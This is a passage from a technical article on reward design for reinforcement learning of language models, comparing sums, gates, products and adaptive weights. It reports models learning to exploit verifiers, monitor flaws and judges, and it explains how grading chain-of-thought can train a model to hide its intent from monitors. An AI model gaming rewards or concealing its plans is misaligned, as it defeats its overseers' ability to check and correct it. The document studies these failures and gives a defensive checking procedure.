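The developers then added a monitor that flagged suspected exploits, with a penalty equal to the reward for a correct program. The penalty cancels the reward for a flagged program that passes the tests, so the monitor works like a second hard gate. A perfect monitor kept exploitation near zero. With a 90% accurate monitor, the model still learned the exploit in one run in three. A monitor based on the model's internal activations was only 80% accurate but prevented the exploit in all three runs, so a monitor's overall accuracy does not predict how well it will work. Less accurate monitors also tended to reduce coding performance, and some models learned to exploit the monitor's flaws.

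Right answers reached by bad reasoning pass a gate even when the verifier makes no mistakes. The lucky guess at the pen problem earns at least the floor, and more if the scorer gives its only step a high score. The process score is the only protection against such answers, and it fails if the scorer cannot detect the bad reasoning.

The model can also learn to raise its process score without reasoning better, as ReCode's model apparently did when trained without a gate. A gate removes the reward for doing this on wrong answers, but a correct answer can still earn a higher reward for a confident tone or a familiar layout.

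These failures can occur together more often when one judge supplies both signals, as in H²R. Suppose one judge accepts 10% of invalid proofs and a separate judge overrates the reasoning in 10% of them. If their errors are independent, both errors occur in 1% of invalid proofs. If a single judge makes both decisions and the same missed flaws cause both errors, they occur together in 10%.

### When the combining rule causes the problem

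Two papers from 2026 show that a model can get worse at its task even when every part of the reward measures what it should, and they attribute this to how the parts are combined.

#### Adaptive weights

Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 10,000 mathematics problems. The model could earn up to one point each for a right answer, the requested format and an acceptable length. The lenient length reward gave the full point for anything up to 2,800 tokens and nothing from 3,000 tokens. With the three rewards weighted equally, the average total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 between steps 35 and 40, while accuracy fell from 25.8% to 9.0%, because the model had switched to short, well-formatted wrong answers.

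The weight condition for sums predicts this danger, because a wrong answer could earn 2 points, while a correct answer in the wrong format and over the length limit earned 1.

Their remedy, Adaptive Multi-Reward Projection (AMRP), keeps the sum but adjusts the weights during training. With $K$ rewards, the weight of reward $i$ is

$$w_i = K\,\frac{S_i V_i P_i}{\sum_j S_j V_j P_j}$$

The formula multiplies three factors to set each reward's weight, but the rewards themselves are still added. $S_i$ is large when the reward's average is below the average of all the rewards, $V_i$ is large when the reward varies a lot, and $P_i$ is large when the reward has stopped improving.

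The table gives average accuracy on MATH-500, AMC and AIME. Before training it was 55.9%.

| Weights | GRPO | GDPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 37.5% | 52.5% | 54.3% |
| AMRP | 60.7% | 57.2% | 57.8% |

With equal weights, the choice of training algorithm alone changed accuracy by 15 to 17 points, so the sum was not the only cause of the collapse. The starting model also mattered, since equal weights raised the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter base model from 8.5% to 15.9%, and AMRP raised it to 18.6%.

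Yuan and colleagues also tried fixed weights of 1.5 for accuracy and 0.75 for each of the other rewards, which gave 45.9%. With those weights, a perfectly presented wrong answer can still tie with a badly presented right one. Yuan and colleagues did not test a larger accuracy weight, a gate or a product of rewards, so their experiments do not show whether AMRP is better than a simple gate.

The size of the gain is also uncertain. The main results come from single runs, and the reported setting had the highest average of the 12 tested. Those averages ranged from 54.5% to 60.7%. Removing any one factor, or adding the three factors instead of multiplying them, gave between 56.3% and 57.6%. These results fall within the range of the 12 settings, so they are weak evidence for the particular formula.

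Averaging can also hide the problem in an evaluation. The paper's own summary score, which averages accuracy, format and length, is 75.4 for the model trained with equal weights and 66.8 for the AMRP model, although the AMRP model is 23 points more accurate.

The same failure appeared in question answering with cited sources. One response cited the document that contained the answer but never stated the answer. AMRP raised average correctness from 38.4% to 43.7% on one model and from 37.4% to 65.7% on another. The correctness reward came from automatic evaluators, and the test used the same measures, so some of these gains could come from exploiting the evaluators.

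AMRP needs particular care when one of the rewards is a process score. By default, it treats all rewards as equally important and shifts weight towards whichever reward lags behind. If accuracy approaches its maximum first, the process score will gain weight, even if it comes from an unreliable judge. A designer can specify a lasting preference for accuracy. Doing so gave 60.2% in the mathematics experiment.

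#### Gates and products put to the test

In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) tested both a gate and a rule equivalent to a product. They combined correctness with one yes-or-no extra reward $b$ at a time. For mathematics, $b$ rewarded either using fewer than 200 tokens or giving a negative number as the answer. The negative-number reward is deliberately useless and imitates a flaw in a grader.

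Their theoretical model explains why an easy extra reward can take over. Suppose a model can either guess or solve. A guess is always brief but right only 10% of the time. Solving gives a right answer 91% of the time, but only 10% of attempts are both right and brief, and the rest are long. The average rewards are:

| Reward | Guessing | Solving |
|---|---|---|
| Equal sum: $c + b$ | 1.10 | 1.01 |
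| Weighted sum: $0.9c + 0.1b$ | 0.19 | 0.83 |
| Pure product: $cb$ | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Gate with a floor: $c(0.5 + 0.5b)$ | 0.10 | 0.51 |

The equal sum rewards guessing more than solving, even though solving is right nine times as often. The product rewards them equally, because each is equally likely to be both right and brief. Only the weighted sum and the gate clearly reward solving more.

Li and colleagues prove that, in this simplified setting, GRPO with an equal sum eventually leads to guessing from any starting point, and that the gate leads to solving. The proofs follow the average update and leave out the randomness of real training.

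With one extra reward and its usual setting, Trust-Anchored Gating is the gate in the table. The paper compares it with other rules on models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The next table gives the chance that at least one of four attempts is right. One of the tested rules takes the smaller of two rewards, which is the same as multiplying them when each is 0 or 1.

| Reward | Brief, 1.7B | Brief, 4B | Negative, 1.7B | Negative, 4B |
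|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 14.0% | 7.6% | 14.0% | 7.6% |
| Correctness only | 48.1% | 63.4% | 48.1% | 63.4% |
| Equal sum | 13.8% | 22.0% | 2.6% | 4.1% |
| Weighted sum, 0.9 and 0.1 | 20.2% | 21.3% | 4.0% | 61.6% |
| Product | 14.2% | 21.9% | 38.7% | 5.1% |
| Gate with a floor | 45.3% | 58.1% | 49.4% | 63.2% |

With the equal sum and the brevity reward, both models ended up giving responses of about nine tokens, just enough to state an answer without any working. With the reward for negative numbers, they made nearly every answer negative.

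The weighted sum failed in three of the four cases, although it always ranks right answers above wrong ones. It failed because GRPO's normalisation cancels the weight in groups where every answer is wrong, so training favours a short wrong answer as strongly with a weight of 0.001 as with 0.1. On the smaller model, every extra weight from 0.1 to 0.5 eventually led to almost entirely negative answers.

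Models trained on the equal sum also collapsed with the normalisation used in Dr. GRPO or MO-GRPO. Like GDPO, MO-GRPO normalises each reward separately within the group. Li and colleagues did not report a language-model run that combined Dr. GRPO with the 0.9 and 0.1 weights. In their theoretical model, that combination favours solving as long as the smaller weight divided by the larger one is below the success rate.

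#### Why the product failed

The product never rewards a wrong answer, so its failure has a different cause. Under the brevity reward, the collapsed models trained on the product were both right and brief in 12.5% and 20.5% of attempts, compared with 16.4% and 33.2% for the models trained with the gate. The gated models would therefore have scored higher on the product than the models trained on it.

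Training had evidently got stuck. Before training, the models' answers were both correct and brief in only 0.6% and 0.3% of attempts, so most groups had no successes to learn from. A guess with no working was more likely to succeed, while a correct solution of ordinary length earned nothing. The gate's floor rewards those longer solutions, so training still reinforces solving the problem while the model learns to be brief.

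Multiplying correctness by the reward for negative numbers can give a nonzero reward only on the roughly 5% of problems whose correct answer is negative, so the other problems give the model no training signal.

A product reward does not always collapse. On two Llama models with a limit of 128 tokens for the brevity reward, it kept accuracy between 55% and 62%. The gate gave 65.7% and 62.7%, and training on correctness alone gave 76.6% on both. HaPRL's product also worked well, probably because its process score is graded, so a correct answer can get some reward even if its working is imperfect.

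The length limit may have made collapse more likely in the main experiment. Responses could have at most 512 tokens, and the untrained models averaged 479 and 497, so many responses were probably cut off before reaching an answer. This also explains the low starting accuracy. By the test in *Correlated Proxies*, the 4-billion-parameter model trained on the equal sum with the brevity reward was not reward hacking, because its accuracy rose from 7.6% to 22.0%. But it clearly failed, since training on correctness alone reached 63.4%.

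#### What the gate cost

For the same model, the gate shortened responses by 44% but lowered single-attempt accuracy from 50.3% to 43.8%. The average gated reward, calculated from the published rates, is 0.31 for the model trained on correctness alone and 0.39 for the one trained with the gate. Reward and accuracy therefore rank the two models in opposite orders, as in the formal definition of reward hacking. Whether this counts as a failure depends on how much the designer values brevity.

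The gate also made wrong answers brief more often, even though it never rewarded them. On the smaller model, 54% of wrong answers were brief after gated training, compared with about 10% after training on correctness alone. A model has no advance information about which answers will be right, so a behavior rewarded in right answers spreads to wrong ones.

A floor of 0.5 would still not prevent guessing on some kinds of problems. On yes-or-no questions, a brief guess is right half the time and earns 0.50 on average, while careful reasoning that is right 90% of the time but always too long earns 0.45.

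In their coding experiments, Li and colleagues rewarded fast programs. The gate kept the pass rate close to that of a model trained on correctness alone, while the equal sum lowered it below the untrained model's. They did not test a product of the rewards on coding. When they rewarded a 30-billion-parameter model for negative answers, accuracy with the equal sum stayed close to that of the correctness-only run for most of training, then fell to 4.4%. Final accuracy was 71.1% with the gate and 70.8% with correctness alone.

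A program measured all these extra rewards exactly, and none of them scored reasoning. The results support gating an easy extra reward on correctness, but they do not show whether a gate can stop the model from learning to exploit a judge.

### The cost of grading the reasoning

A reasoning model's chain of thought is the working it writes before its answer. A process reward may grade this text, but developers also read it to detect misbehaviour, since a model that plans to replace its own tests, for example, might write down the plan. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) found that training a model against a chain-of-thought monitor can teach it to hide its intent (*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*).

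OpenAI stated in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) that its automated graders do not see the chain of thought during training. However, graders accidentally did see it during some of the training of recent OpenAI models. In *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, Redwood Research examined OpenAI's evidence that this had not made the models harder to monitor, and mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis.

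A gate does not remove the pressure to hide intent. Failed attempts earn 0 whatever their reasoning, but an attempt that exploits the verifier passes the gate, and the grader then scores its reasoning. Suppose two responses use the same exploit, but one admits the plan and gets a process score $p$ of 0, while the other gives an innocent explanation and gets 1. An outcome reward would treat them equally, but under $c(0.6 + 0.4p)$ they earn 0.6 and 1.0, so training favours the response that hides the exploit.

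VeriGate applies its step scores only when every attempt in a group fails, so it would not grade a successful exploit. The scores still influence how the model reasons in failed attempts, and any habits it learns there could carry over to other attempts.

There is still a reasonable case for process rewards. An outcome reward does not guarantee informative reasoning either, and adding rewards for the quality of the reasoning helped in the puzzle experiments by Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues. The risk that a model learns to hide its plans also depends on the kind of score. A program that checks whether 84 − 15 equals 69 gives the model little reason to hide a plan, but a judge that penalizes suspicious intentions does give it a reason, and a judge of general quality may do so unintentionally.

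OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* offers some reassurance, since a model that cannot easily control its reasoning will find it harder to disguise. But training against a grader could teach a model that control. According to The Next Web's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026), safety researchers believe that OpenAI's Astra does less of its reasoning in visible text. That would limit both monitoring and process rewards, because a scorer can grade only what the model writes.

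A designer can avoid much of the conflict by asking for a written solution after the chain of thought and grading only the solution. A judge can still penalise a lucky guess with no supporting argument, although the solution may not describe how the model found the answer. OpenAI has released datasets and code for measuring how well the chain of thought supports monitoring. Running such tests before and after training would show whether a process reward has made the chain of thought less useful for monitoring.

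### A checking procedure

These checks need saved attempts from regular points in training, including failed attempts. Each attempt needs a recorded process score, even when the gate excludes that score from the reward.

1. Plot each part of the reward separately, and plot the process score separately for right and wrong answers. Plot response length too, because accuracy can hide a collapse on hard problems. In one of Li and colleagues' control runs, a 3-billion-parameter model collapsed to answers of about eight tokens but still had 17.2% accuracy, against 20.1% for training on correctness alone.

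2. Track the share of wrong answers with high process scores. Some increase is normal if good habits spread from right answers. Read a sample to see whether the working has improved or only sounds better. If fluent nonsense scores well, the scorer is probably rewarding it among right answers too.

3. Score the same attempts with a second judge that plays no part in training, preferably a different kind of model. If the training judge's scores keep rising while the second judge's stay flat or fall, the model is probably learning the first judge's preferences. The two judges may share a bias, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than disagreement.

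4. Check accepted answers by hand, and run programs against more thorough tests in an environment they cannot alter. Choose some attempts at random and some from those with the highest rewards. If 5% of accepted answers are wrong, a random sample of 50 has a 92% chance of including at least one. Record lucky guesses separately from verifier errors, because they call for different repairs.

5. Rerun training without the gate and with the outcome reward alone, keeping the data, scorer and number of steps the same. The first comparison tests the gate, and the second tests whether the process score is worth using at all. Use several random seeds. If an exploit appears in a third of runs, three runs will miss it 30% of the time. Continue each run for as long as the planned training, since the collapse of the 30-billion-parameter model came late.
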